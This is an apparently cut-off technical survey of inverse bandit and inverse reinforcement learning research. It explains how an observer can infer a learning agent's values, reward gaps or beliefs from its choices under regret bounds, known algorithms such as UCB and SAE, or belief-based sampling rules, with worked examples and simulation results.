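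Even when a bidder has no regret, its bids can leave a range of possible values for a click. Suppose the advertiser had always bid medium and had no regret. Moving from low to medium bought 30 more clicks for $30, so a click must be worth at least $1. Moving from medium to high would have bought 20 more for $33, so a click is worth at most $1.65. Intermediate bids would narrow this range. The paper assumes that bids can vary continuously and that each extra click costs more than the last. Under those assumptions, a bidder with no regret reveals its value exactly, because the value equals the cost of one more click.

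The observer can also narrow the set of compatible values by assuming a more competent agent, one with low swap regret. Such an agent couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another, for instance by changing all its low bids to medium ones and leaving the rest alone. This condition is stricter than low regret against a fixed bid, so it rules out more values.

The method's main weakness is that the observer infers competence and goals from the same record. Choosing the value with the least regret means choosing the goal that makes the agent look most competent. Hartline and his co-authors have proposed that regulators audit pricing algorithms for swap regret, using a similar calculation to estimate each seller's unknown costs. But Hartline describes a 2025 simulation in which sellers whose learning algorithms had settled on prices above the competitive level could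 pass the audit, because those prices looked competitive for a seller with higher costs.

The method also requires knowing what the alternative bids would have earned. Hartline says a similar method works without that information if the agent explores enough and the observer knows its exploration probabilities. But those probabilities are facts about the algorithm, and this view holds that the observer needs only a regret bound.

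### Prices that change from round to round

A click's value is one unknown number, but in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019), Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues consider an agent with k arms whose values may be unrelated. Each arm i has a fixed mean reward v_i between 0 and 1, which the agent has to learn, and a cost that changes from round to round. The agent and the observer both see the costs before the agent chooses, but only the agent sees the reward. The best arm in each round is the one with the highest value minus cost, and the agent's regret is the total it loses by not always choosing that arm. In real auctions, advertisers learn the cost of an advert only afterwards, so the model treats recent costs as a good guide to current ones.

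The changing costs let the observer estimate the difference between two arms' values, d = v_1 − v_2. Suppose the agent chooses arm 1 over arm 2 in 1,000 rounds when arm 1 costs 0.3 more, and the observer knows that its total regret is at most 20. If d is below 0.3, the agent loses at least 0.3 − d in each of these rounds. Then 1,000 × (0.3 − d) can't exceed 20, so d must be at least 0.28. Now suppose the agent also chooses arm 2 in 1,000 rounds when arm 1 costs 0.35 more. By the same reasoning, d is at most 0.37. The observer has therefore bounded d, the cost difference at which the agent switches arms, without seeing any rewards or knowing how the agent learns.

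Longer records tighten these limits because the regret per round falls. But the precision also depends on which prices the agent faces. If the extra cost is only ever 0.3 or 0.35, the observer can never narrow d to less than the range between those two values.

Alaei and colleagues turn this reasoning into a prediction algorithm. The observer assumes a bound f(T) on the agent's regret and keeps the set of all value vectors consistent with the agent's choices so far. In each round, it finds the arm that is best for the largest share of that set, by volume, and plays it. In the example, the set contains values of d between 0.28 and 0.37. If arm 1 now costs 0.3 more, it is better for about three-quarters of the set, so the observer predicts arm 1.

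A wrong prediction is informative. If the agent takes arm 2, either its true values lie in the quarter of the set that favours arm 2, or it has used up some of its limited regret. The proof considers each pair of predicted and chosen arms separately and shows that the loss from the i-th mistake on a pair is at most proportional to (f(T) + 1)/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like ln T, so the observer's total regret, measured by the agent's own values, is

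O(k⁴ (f(T) + 1) log T).

The observer's regret therefore grows at nearly the same rate as the agent's. The score is regret rather than the number of correct predictions because an agent may choose arbitrarily between two equally good arms. If the best arm always leads by some minimum margin, the number of wrong predictions is at most roughly this regret bound divided by the margin.

The constants in the proof are large. With two arms, a million rounds and an agent whose regret is at most 20, they give a bound of about 600,000, or 0.6 per round. If the regret is still at most 20 after a billion rounds, the bound is about 900,000, or less than 0.001 per round. Some loss is unavoidable, because an observer can't predict a choice between arms it knows nothing about. Alaei and colleagues construct a sequence of costs that makes a new pair of arms affordable in each round, so that any observer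 loses at least k/4 in total, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

Sublinear regret alone isn't enough for this theorem. An agent whose regret grows like T/ln T is a low-regret demonstrator, but multiplying that by log T gives a bound proportional to T, which guarantees nothing about the observer's average loss. The agent's regret has to grow more slowly than T/ln T, and the observer has to know a specific bound.

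The theorem also requires the agent's regret to stay below f(t) at every time t, while the definition of a low-regret demonstrator requires low regret only with a probability that tends to one. If the agent exceeds the bound even once, the observer may permanently discard the true values, however well the agent plays later. The relapsing learner described earlier satisfies the definition, but over an endless run it would repeatedly exceed any sublinear bound.

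If the horizon is fixed in advance, the observer can fix this by using a constant B as its regret bound in every round. Regret measured in gaps never decreases, so if it is at most B at the end of the run, it was at most B throughout. The theorem then holds for every run that ends with regret at most B, which is nearly every run for a low-regret demonstrator and a suitable B. However, the definition guarantees only that such a B exists, so the observer needs another source for its value.

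### Doing as well as an imperfect demonstrator

The observer doesn't need a known bound if it only wants to perform about as well as the demonstrator. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many acceptable answers, such as the maths problems that experts solve to provide training examples for a language model. The observer sees each question and the demonstrator's answer, but no rewards. Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward function is on a known finite list, ℛ, but they allow any way of answering, whereas much of the theory in this area assumes that the demonstrator's way of answering belongs to a small known family.

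Their algorithm gives every reward function on the list a weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer with the highest weighted total reward, then sees the demonstrator's answer. It raises the weight of reward functions under which its own answer was poor and lowers the weight of those under which the demonstrator's answer was poor. This choice of answer ensures that the total weight never rises. When answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right, the true reward function's weight doubles each time the algorithm makes a mistake. That weight can't exceed the starting total of |ℛ|, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|ℛ| mistakes, or 19 for a list of a million reward functions.

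For an imperfect demonstrator, the bound depends on the demonstrator's own shortfall, the total reward it loses compared with the best answer to each question. If the algorithm changes its weights in moderate steps, then

observer's shortfall ≤ 2 × demonstrator's shortfall + 2 log₂|ℛ|.

If the list has a million entries and the demonstrator loses 100 over 10,000 questions, the observer loses at most 240. An observer that knows the demonstrator's shortfall in advance can choose a better step size. When the shortfall is large, this observer loses more than the demonstrator by an amount on the order of √(shortfall × log|ℛ|).

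This result is the best support for assuming only that the demonstrator has low regret, and nothing about its algorithm. It holds with certainty for any sequence of questions and answers, and the observer doesn't need to know how good the demonstrator is. If every round asks the same question, this is a bandit problem and the shortfall is the regret, so anyone who watches a low-regret demonstrator can achieve low regret too. The list of reward functions can be long, because its length affects the shortfall only logarithmically. With five arms and mean rewards rounded to the nearest hundredth, the list has about ten billion entries, which add only about 66 to the observer's shortfall.

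But the observer can achieve this without learning what the demonstrator wants. The inequality holds for every reward function on the list at once, with both shortfalls measured by that function, so the algorithm does not need to identify the true one. Joshi and colleagues state that recovering the reward function is harder, and is impossible from demonstrations alone. For example, if every answer is correct, an observer can earn as much reward as the demonstrator without seeing any demonstrations.

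*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) extends the analysis to an observer that may give several answers and is judged by the best of them. Suppose only one of two answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it 52 per cent of the time. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, an observer limited to one answer has to detect this slight preference, which takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². An observer allowed two answers can give both and needs no examples.

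Chakraborty and Ma prove that the advantage of giving two or more answers is general. The number of examples needed then grows only like 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is, while with one answer it can grow like 1/ε². When rewards are 0 or 1 and the list contains a million functions, the better of the observer's two answers falls behind the demonstrator's by at most 34 in total, however long the run. A second answer helps most when the demonstrator stays poor, because a low-regret demonstrator's average shortfall tends to zero, so an observer with only one answer also catches up fairly quickly. An observer who gives two answers doesn't have to decide which one the demonstrator prefers, so the method makes imitation easier without making the demonstrator's goals any clearer.

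### When there are no prices

In the original bandit problem, arms have no visible costs, but low regret is still enough to identify the best arm. Each pull of a worse arm adds at least the smallest gap, Δ_min, to the regret, so the demonstrator pulls worse arms at most R_T/Δ_min times. If regret is sublinear, this is a vanishing fraction of the rounds, so the best arm eventually gets most of the pulls. A low-regret demonstrator has sublinear regret with high probability, so the probability that its most-played arm is the best one tends to one. Alaei and colleagues make the same point when they explain why costs need to change in their model. Without changing costs, an observer could predict the agent by picking the arm it has played most.

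The observer can also bound how far the most-played arm is from the best after a finite number of rounds. With K arms, the demonstrator pulls the most-played arm at least T/K times, so that arm's gap is at most K·R_T/T. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a regret of at most 60, the most-played arm is within 0.012 of the best. This holds even if the arms are too similar for the demonstrator to have told them apart.

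A regret bound puts an upper limit on each of the other gaps, but no lower limit above zero. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the worse arm 300 times and its regret is at most 60. The gap is then at most 0.2, but it could be 0.02 or 0.0001, because a smaller gap means less regret for the same number of pulls.

The rule of choosing the value with the least regret fails in a bandit problem without prices. A constant reward gives zero regret on every record of pulls, so the rule always selects indifference between the arms. The rule works in an auction because bidders pay known prices, and a bidder who puts no value on clicks would regret paying for them. Without prices, the record doesn't show what the demonstrator would give up for a better arm.

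The stronger regret guarantee behind the Lai–Robbins bound also gives a lower limit on the gap between an arm and the best one, because an arm that such a demonstrator rarely pulls must be clearly worse than the best. Suppose the observer knows that the best arm pays a coin 70 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator pulls another arm 158 times in a million rounds. Unless the run is unusual, the bound implies that this arm pays at most about 50 per cent of the time, so the gap is at least about 0.2. If the observer also knows that regret is at most 60, the gap is at most 60/158, or about 0.38. More rounds needn't narrow this range much, because a more cautious demonstrator facing a larger gap can produce the same counts.

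The definition of a low-regret demonstrator doesn't guarantee even that lower limit, because it also allows explore-then-commit. Guo and colleagues use explore-then-commit to argue that the observer must know the demonstrator's algorithm.

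## The view that the observer must also know the algorithm

A regret bound and a count of pulls give an upper bound on an arm's gap but no lower bound. Guo and colleagues want the observer to recover the gap itself. In their inverse bandit problem, the observer estimates every arm's mean from a single record of pulls. The observer already knows the best arm's mean, though not which arm it belongs to, so estimating the means is equivalent to estimating the gaps. They judge an estimate μ̂_i by its expected error, E|μ̂_i − μ_i|, which averages over the random rewards and any randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

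Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, had already used the name "inverse bandit" for the problem of a robot watching a person learn what she likes. They simply include the person's learning rule in the problem statement, whereas Guo and colleagues give reasons why the observer needs it.

### Why low regret isn't enough

Their first reason is explore-then-commit. Its regret of order T^(2/3) makes it a low-regret demonstrator, but its exploratory pulls don't depend on the rewards.

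Suppose a demonstrator has two arms and a million rounds, and pulls the arms at random for the first 10,000 rounds before committing to one. Each arm's average then comes from about 5,000 rewards. If the gap between the arms is 0.2, the difference between the averages is within a few hundredths of 0.2, so the demonstrator commits to the better arm. It does the same if the gap is 0.4, so the observer gets the same kind of record and can't tell which gap produced it. Luck would affect the final choice only if the gap were around 0.01 or less, and even then only one decision in the record would depend on the rewards.

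An observer who knew that the demonstrator used explore-then-commit would still learn nothing about the size of the gap. So the example proves that some low-regret demonstrators don't reveal their gaps to anyone, which is slightly different from the view it supports. The observer must at least know that it isn't watching one of these demonstrators, and low regret doesn't guarantee that. Guo and colleagues call the missing property instance-adaptivity, meaning that the sequence of pulls changes when the gaps change.

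Suppose the observer does know that the demonstrator adapts, and that it pulls each bad arm about ln T/Δ_i² times, up to some constant. SAE and UCB both behave this way. The observer could then turn the formula round and estimate the gap from the number of pulls:

Δ̂_i = C_0 · √(ln T / n_i),

with the same constant C_0 for every arm. This would work for a whole family of algorithms, but Guo and colleagues show that its error doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

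The reason is that different algorithms have different constants. With the margins that Guo and colleagues use, a UCB demonstrator pulls the worse arm about 660 times in a million rounds if the gap is 0.2, and an SAE demonstrator pulls it equally often if the gap is 0.41. After a billion rounds the count is about 1,030, and the gap could be 0.2 under UCB or 0.40 under SAE. The observer has a thousand times as much data but the same twofold uncertainty. Guo and colleagues tried four values of C_0 against a UCB demonstrator, from 0.2 to 1.5. On any one record, the estimate from the largest value is 7.5 times the estimate from the smallest.

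The order of the pulls would distinguish SAE from UCB, since SAE permanently stops pulling the bad arm while UCB keeps returning to it. But order doesn't help if the observer doesn't know how cautious a UCB demonstrator is, because doubling both its margins and all the gaps leaves the order of its choices nearly unchanged.

The right constant depends on the algorithm. In the long run, it is √2 for this version of UCB and √8 for SAE. So pull counts contain the information, but an observer can use it only with the right constant, and choosing that constant requires knowing the algorithm.

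### A limit on any estimate

Before building estimators, Guo and colleagues ask how accurate one could possibly be. Their answer holds for every demonstrator algorithm and every method of estimation, including methods designed for that algorithm. Take any instance whose arms pay one coin or nothing, with means between 1/4 and 3/4. For each arm i other than the best, there is a second instance such that, on at least one of the two,

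E|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≥ (1/16) · min(1/√E[n_i], 1),

where E[n_i] is the expected number of pulls of arm i on the original instance. The theorem needs two instances because any single one is easy to get right by luck. An observer who always answers "0.5" has no error at all when the mean happens to be 0.5.

The proof compares two instances that differ only in the mean of arm i, by a small amount ε. An observer with accurate estimates on both instances could tell them apart, so accurate estimation on both is impossible if the instances can't be distinguished. The larger of the two errors is at least (ε/2)(1 − D), where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two instances give to any event in the demonstrator's run.

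The limit on D depends on how often arm i is pulled, since the other arms have the same reward distributions in both instances. The inequality from Kaufmann and colleagues that limits how differently an algorithm can behave on two instances gives D ≤ √(E[n_i] · KL/2). For means in this range, KL is at most (16/3)ε², so D ≤ ε√(8E[n_i]/3). A larger ε increases the error from confusing the instances but also makes them easier to tell apart. The best balance is at ε ≈ 0.31/√E[n_i], which keeps D at or below one half and gives an error of at least 0.077/√E[n_i], slightly more than the bound in the theorem.

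With 100 expected pulls, for example, ε is about 0.03, so the arm gives a reward half the time on one instance and 53 per cent of the time on the other. The average of 100 such rewards is typically off by 0.05, so even the best test would pick the right instance at most three times in four. The resulting limit on the error is 0.006. With 10,000 pulls, the limit falls to 0.0006.

Guo and colleagues note that the same limit applies to an observer who sees every reward, which changes how one should read the theorem. The proof counts the evidence in the actions and the rewards together, so an observer who can't see the rewards can do no better. The theorem captures ordinary sampling error. If the demonstrator has tried an arm only 100 times, no one can estimate its mean more precisely than those 100 samples allow.

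An observer also may not be able to reach the limit. In the example above, explore-then-commit pulled the worse arm about 5,000 times, which puts the limit below 0.001, yet the observer couldn't tell a gap of 0.2 from one of 0.4. The observer needs pulls to estimate a gap, but they help only if the demonstrator reacts to the rewards.

### Reading the gap from the last pull

SAE's behavior is the most convenient for the observer, because when it drops an arm depends on the gap. The observer first takes the most-pulled arm as the best. For every other arm, it finds the round of the last pull, which Guo and colleagues call the switching round, counts that arm's pulls up to that round, and calculates the demonstrator's margin. The estimated gap is twice that margin.

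Suppose the horizon is 10,000, α is 0, and the demonstrator drops one of two arms after 295 pulls. The margin is then √(2 ln 10,000/295) = 0.25, so the estimated gap is 0.50. If the best arm pays a coin 70 per cent of the time, the other pays one about 20 per cent of the time.

This works because SAE drops an arm once its average is two margins below the highest. After 294 passes the demonstrator kept the arm, so the difference between the averages was less than two margins, which then equalled 0.501. After 295 passes it dropped the arm, so the difference was at least 0.500. One more reward from each arm can't have moved the difference by more than 0.007. The observer, who has seen no rewards, therefore knows the difference to within a hundredth of a coin.

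That difference differs slightly from the true gap because the demonstrator's averages contain sampling error. With means of 0.7 and 0.2 and 295 pulls of each arm, the typical error is 0.035. This error is by far the larger part of the observer's uncertainty and would remain even if the observer could see the rewards.

UCB never drops an arm, so the observer needs a different switching round. Guo and colleagues use the last round in which the demonstrator pulls arm i and after which it pulls the best arm at least once. The estimated gap is the difference between the two arms' margins in that round. Suppose a UCB demonstrator with the same horizon pulls the worse arm for the 62nd and last time in round 9,000, when it has pulled the better arm 8,938 times. The margins are 0.545 and 0.045, so the estimated gap is again 0.50.

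The demonstrator chose the worse arm in round 9,000, so that arm's total (its average plus its margin) was at least as high as the better arm's. In round 9,001 it went back to the better arm, so the order had reversed, and the two totals must have been almost equal in between. When the totals are equal, the averages differ by as much as the margins do, and the observer can compute the margins from the counts.

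In this example, the UCB demonstrator has a regret of 31 and the SAE demonstrator has a regret of 147. The lower regret leaves the observer of the UCB run with a larger typical error, 0.051 against 0.035, because the worse arm's average is based on 62 rewards instead of 295.

The gap is 0.50 in both runs, and using the wrong estimator gets it badly wrong. In the UCB run, the SAE estimator, which is twice the margin, gives 1.09, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the SAE run, the demonstrator has pulled both arms equally often at the switching round, so their margins are the same and the UCB estimator gives a gap of zero.

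For either algorithm, used with its own estimator, Guo and colleagues prove that

E|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≤ C · √(ln(E[n_i]·√K) / E[n_i]),

where K is the number of arms and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the instance. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this matches the lower limit. The logarithm adds a factor of about 2.5 for two arms and 295 pulls. An observer who saw the rewards and averaged them would have an error of order 1/√n_i, so not seeing them costs very little, provided the observer knows the algorithm.

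The hard part of the proof is showing that the demonstrator's averages are accurate at the switching round. An arm with low rewards at first gets fewer pulls, so later rewards are less likely to correct its average, which tends to be too low. The switching round also depends on the same random rewards. For UCB, Guo and colleagues also have to show that the demonstrator has pulled the best arm often enough by then. The theorem needs a horizon long enough for the most-pulled arm to be the best one with high probability. With two arms and α = 0, its condition requires about 1,940 rounds for a gap of 0.5 and about 15,400 for a gap of 0.2. Guo and colleagues don't give a value for C, so the theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not its size in a particular run.

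### Better demonstrators reveal less

With two arms, the number of pulls of the worse arm is the regret divided by the gap. Substituting this into both limits, and ignoring logarithms, Guo and colleagues find that the observer's error is of order

√(Δ / E[R_T]).

SAE and UCB with their estimators achieve this, and no other combination of demonstrator and estimator can do better. The demonstrator has to incur four times as much regret for the observer's error to halve.

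A demonstrator with logarithmic regret is close to the best possible learner, but the observer's error shrinks only like 1/√(ln T), as Petriconi and colleagues also point out. Halving the error requires quadrupling ln T, for example by going from 10^4 rounds to 10^16. At a million choices a second, that would take more than 300 years. The estimate is consistent, since the error tends to zero, but in practice the error will not get much smaller than it was after the first ten thousand rounds.

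Raising α makes the demonstrator more informative. The table gives typical values for SAE with two arms whose means are 0.7 and 0.2.

| Rounds | α | Pulls of worse arm | Regret | Typical error in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 295 | 147 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1,152 | 576 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 0 | 442 | 221 | 0.029 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 3,920 | 1,960 | 0.010 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 663 | 332 | 0.024 |
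| 1 billion | 0.25 | 22,600 | 11,300 | 0.004 |

At α = 0.25, halving the error from its value at 10,000 rounds takes about 1.9 million rounds. Over a billion rounds, this demonstrator loses about a hundred-thousandth of a coin more per round than the one with α = 0, but the observer's estimate is six times as accurate. Both are low-regret demonstrators, so the definition doesn't capture this large difference for the observer.

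The observer also measures very bad arms less accurately, because the demonstrator gives up on them after few pulls. But the number of pulls is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the error grows only in proportion to the gap. In the SAE examples with 10,000 rounds, the error is 7 or 8 per cent of the gap whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.2.

Regret alone doesn't make a demonstrator informative, since explore-then-commit has a lot of regret but reveals little. Chan and colleagues give a contrasting example, a person who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" by pulling the same arm again if it has just given a reward and switching if it hasn't. Her regret grows linearly because she never settles on one arm, but an observer who knows her rule can infer every reward from her next choice.

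Chan and colleagues studied what a robot could do with this information. In their set-up, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the reward. They prove that a robot paired with a win-stay, lose-shift player can match the best possible regret. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a pair had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone. How much an observer can learn depends on how closely the demonstrator's choices follow the rewards, and they can follow the rewards closely without passing the low-regret test, and vice versa.

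### Simulated runs and battery data

Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated demonstrators. In the main experiment, two arms had mean rewards of 1 and 0.5, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation of 1 was twice the gap between the means. They ran UCB 100 times with α at 0.15 and 0.25, over horizons from 500 to 5,000 rounds, and repeated the design with 250 runs of SAE. Regret was higher in the more exploratory setting, and the observer's estimates had smaller errors.

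The curves for the two settings coincided when squared error was plotted against regret instead of the number of rounds. On logarithmic scales their slope was close to −1, so doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, which had four arms with means 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the observer's error was largest for the worst arm.

For a more realistic case, Guo and colleagues used data on 224 battery-charging protocols, with lifetimes counted in charging cycles. They fitted a normal distribution to each protocol's lifetimes, using a mix of laboratory measurements and physical simulations, and chose 20 protocols that span the range. They then ran 250 searches for the best one, using a UCB algorithm with α = 0.25. They adjusted the algorithm's margins to the noise in the data, and the observer knew the adjustment.

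At high temperature, where lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles, the observer's estimates for the protocols examined improved as the search went on. At low temperature, lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 cycles, so all the protocols were close to the best. With four protocols, one lasted about equally long at both temperatures. The observer estimated its lifetime more accurately at low temperature, because its smaller gap from the best protocol kept the algorithm trying it for longer.

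Guo and colleagues also simulated a search through data on fruit-fly genes that affect how the influenza virus replicates. Increasing the number of genes from 100 to 400 made little difference to the error for a gene that was in every set. This fits the theorem, in which the number of arms appears only inside the logarithm.

All these experiments check the theory under its central assumption. The observer knew which algorithm made the choices and with what settings, because the same researchers programmed both the observer and the algorithm. The battery rewards come partly from real measurements, but the choices were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a real laboratory's log.

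### When actions share their rewards

In the standard bandit problem, the demonstrator learns nothing about the other arms from pulling one. This is unrealistic for films, since someone who dislikes three horror films will probably dislike a fourth. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to actions that share features. Each action a is a list of d numbers, such as a film's scores for horror and comedy. Its mean reward is the weighted sum ⟨a, θ⟩, where θ lists how much each feature is worth. The observer tries to recover θ.

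The demonstrator uses phased elimination, a relative of SAE. In phase ℓ it plays a chosen mix of the surviving actions until it can estimate the reward of each to within a fraction ι of 2^(−ℓ). It then fits θ to the rewards from that phase and drops every action whose estimated reward is more than 2 · 2^(−ℓ) below the highest. Each phase halves the allowed error, so it takes about four times as many rounds as the one before.

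Guo and colleagues' method doesn't work here, because every reward changes the demonstrator's estimates for all the actions at once. Guha and colleagues use the actions that the demonstrator drops in the last phase, L. These actions survived the previous phase, so with high probability their rewards are within 4(1 + ι) · 2^(−L) of the best action's. The observer assigns all of them a reward in the middle of this range. With six phases and ι = 0.5, for instance, it assumes they are 0.047 below the best, which is off by at most 0.047. It then picks d of these actions and solves for the θ that best fits their assumed rewards.

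Actions with nearly the best reward may also be nearly identical to the best action. An observer learns little about which features a viewer likes from ten films that are almost the same. Guha and colleagues therefore assume that the action set includes varied actions with nearly the best reward. In each of d directions around the best action, there must be another action whose reward is lower by a small amount, roughly s, but which differs from the best by an angle of at least s^(1/ω). The number ω describes the shape of the action set near the best action. It is 1 if the set comes to a sharp corner there, and larger the flatter the set is.

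Under this assumption, the observer's error relative to the length of θ is of order

T^((1−ω)/(2ω)),

with further factors that depend on the number of features and the range of the actions. At a sharp corner the exponent is 0 and the theorem promises no improvement. On a sphere, the reward lost grows with the square of the angle, so ω is 2 and the error shrinks like T^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. As ω grows, the rate approaches T^(−1/2), which Guha and colleagues show is the best that any estimator can achieve, up to logarithms. For d features, their lower limit is of order √(d/T).

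This is far better than the 1/√(ln T) rate of a standard bandit with logarithmic regret. The improvement is consistent with the trade-off, because phased elimination explores much more. Its regret guarantee is of order √T, and a dense set of actions always contains some that are hard to distinguish from the best one.

In simulations, Guha and colleagues drew 4,000 actions from the surface of a sphere and of two other shapes. Over 100 trials with six to eight features, the error on the sphere fell roughly as T^(−0.43) to T^(−0.49), faster than the theorem guarantees. With eight features, the observer's relative error was 0.28, compared with 1.14 for the demonstrator. The observer may have done better because Guha and colleagues gave it both the best action and that action's reward.

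They also used MovieLens, a collection of 25 million film ratings. From a sample of 6,000 users and 4,000 films, they computed d numbers for each user and each film such that multiplying a user's numbers by a film's reproduced the ratings. They used a user's numbers as θ, ran phased elimination for six phases with the films as actions, and averaged the results over ten users.

| Features | Observer's relative error | Demonstrator's relative error |
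|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 37% | 4% |
| 6 | 36% | 14% |
| 8 | 50% | 46% |

An error of 29 per cent in the simplest case is large, given that the demonstrator had found θ almost exactly. The experiment uses real ratings, but the films were chosen by an algorithm that Guha and colleagues concede is less popular in practice than its rivals. They name the restriction to this one algorithm and the assumption about the action set as fundamental limitations of their work.

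### Observers who don't know the algorithm

One objection is that observers rarely know a demonstrator's algorithm. Guo and colleagues reply that the assumption is reasonable in experiment design, where they call algorithms like UCB the "gold standard". A laboratory's methods section may well state which algorithm picked the next trial, and a reader with the sequence of trials but not the results could then apply their estimator. This reply is fair for machines running published software, but it doesn't cover shoppers, film viewers or companies with secret bidding programs.

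Guo and colleagues' other reply concerns an observer who knows the type of algorithm but not its settings. Suppose an SAE demonstrator with a horizon of 10,000 drops one arm after 295 pulls and another after 1,180. If the setting α is 0, the estimated gaps between these arms and the best arm are 0.50 and 0.25. If α is 0.25, they are 0.99 and 0.49. The first gap is twice the second in both cases. Changing α multiplies all the estimated gaps by the same factor, so an observer who doesn't know α can still learn their ratios, which Guo and colleagues argue is enough for many purposes.

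With only two arms, though, there is just one gap and so no ratio, and the observer learns only which arm is better. The observer also can't use ratios alone to predict how the demonstrator will respond to a change. After a penalty of 0.1 on the best arm, the demonstrator should stay with that arm if the gaps are 0.50 and 0.25, but switch if they are 0.10 and 0.05. The observer would need to learn one gap from another source, and could then calculate the others from the ratios.

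Chan and colleagues measured what happens when the observer assumes the wrong rule. They simulated people choosing among four arms using one of five learning rules, and showed the observer only five choices. An observer who knew the rule always assigned the true means a higher probability density after seeing the choices than before. A second observer assumed that the person already knew the best arm and made occasional random mistakes. For three of the five rules, including Thompson sampling, the second observer's beliefs about the true means became worse than if it had ignored the choices.

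The results were less clear-cut when the robot had to help the player. Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot to assist each kind of player over 50 rounds, then paired each robot with the other kinds. An ε-greedy player gained 2.1 coins from the robot trained for her and lost between 0.1 and 4 with any other. But the robot trained for ε-greedy players also raised the rewards of the other three imperfect learners by 0.3 to 1.8 coins. A rough model of how someone learns can therefore be enough to help them, even when it is too rough to measure a gap precisely.

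Both of Guo and colleagues' estimators depend on a demonstrator that follows its margins exactly, so that even a difference of one pull is informative. A Thompson sampler might return to a bad arm because of an unlikely draw, so its last pull of that arm doesn't mark the point where two totals were equal. Guo and colleagues leave randomized demonstrators to future work, and note that people are also known to randomize their choices.

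## The view that the observer should model beliefs and updates

The estimators for SAE and UCB fail when the demonstrator randomizes, but the observer can use its choice probabilities instead. If the demonstrator currently plays one arm 84 per cent of the time and another 16 per cent, those probabilities show how strongly it prefers the first.

The demonstrator's actions show what it believes about the arms, and those beliefs may be wrong. Petriconi and colleagues have the observer infer these beliefs. They argue that an agent that is still learning chooses based on its beliefs, and that without further information, an observer can learn nothing else about rewards from its actions.

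For some purposes, the observer needs to know what the demonstrator believes. Suppose a film viewer has seen two westerns, both bad, and now thinks she dislikes westerns. A service predicting what she will watch tonight needs to know this. Whether she would enjoy a good western won't affect her choices until she watches one. Similarly, a health authority checking whether doctors have adopted a new guideline needs to know what they now consider important, whether or not they are right.

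Estimating the demonstrator's beliefs also avoids the limit that its sampling error places on recovering true rewards. If the first few rewards from an arm happen to be low, the observer's estimate of the arm's true mean suffers, but its estimate of the demonstrator's belief doesn't, because the belief reflects those low rewards. The demonstrator therefore doesn't have to do extra exploration just to make the arms' true means easier to estimate. Petriconi and colleagues add that a second learner could start from the recovered beliefs and improve on them, even if they are biased.

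The drawback is that the observer inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. A service designed to help the viewer enjoy more films, including westerns, needs more information than her current opinion of westerns.

### From choice probabilities to believed gaps

Petriconi and colleagues assume normally distributed rewards and a demonstrator that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. At any time it has an estimated mean μ_a for each arm a and an uncertainty σ_a, the standard deviation of its belief about that mean. Thompson sampling turns such beliefs into choices, but with more than two arms there is no simple formula for the resulting probabilities. They therefore study a family of close relatives, which they call v-LITE sampling, where the demonstrator plays arm a with probability

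q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a).

Here v is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ is a threshold the demonstrator sets so that the probabilities add up to 1. An arm whose estimate is far above the threshold, relative to its uncertainty, gets most of the pulls. For an arm below the threshold, more uncertainty raises the probability of a pull, so the demonstrator keeps exploring arms it knows little about.

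One version of v is Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which approximates Thompson sampling closely but has no proven regret guarantee. The other is Ψ(x) = exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)²/8), which gives regret of at most order √(TK) for K arms, ignoring logarithmic factors.

An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards. Write z_a for the number at which v equals q_a. Then μ_a = κ + z_a·σ_a, and the unknown threshold cancels when the observer subtracts one arm's estimate from another's:

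μ_1 − μ_2 = z_1·σ_1 − z_2·σ_2.

The observer can calculate the uncertainties without seeing any rewards, because they depend only on how often the demonstrator has pulled each arm. If the demonstrator starts with independent beliefs of variance σ_0² and the rewards have noise of variance α², then after n_a pulls

σ_a² = 1/(1/σ_0² + n_a/α²).

Suppose both variances are 1, v is Φ, and the demonstrator has pulled arm 1 ninety-nine times and arm 2 twenty-four times. The uncertainties are then 0.1 and 0.2. If the demonstrator now plays arm 1 with probability 0.84 and arm 2 with probability 0.16, then z_1 = 0.99 and z_2 = −0.99. Arm 1's estimate is about 0.1 above the threshold and arm 2's is about 0.2 below it, so the demonstrator believes the gap is 0.30.

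With exact probabilities, this recovers the demonstrator's belief exactly, but the true gap between the arms could be quite different. The demonstrator's uncertainty about the gap is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, so a true gap of 0.1 or 0.5 would be plausible under its beliefs.

The method doesn't require the observer to know the demonstrator's exact algorithm, but the choice of v affects the estimate of the believed gap. If v is Ψ, the same probabilities and pulls imply a believed gap of 0.39. If the demonstrator uses Thompson sampling, which has a simple formula for two arms, they imply a gap of 0.22. All three rules imply that the demonstrator prefers the same arm, but the largest estimate is 1.75 times the smallest.

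### Relevant rounds and coverage

The inversion becomes unstable when the demonstrator is nearly sure which arm is best. The table uses Φ, with the uncertainties kept at 0.1 and 0.2, to show the effect of a 0.02 error in the observer's estimate of arm 1's probability.

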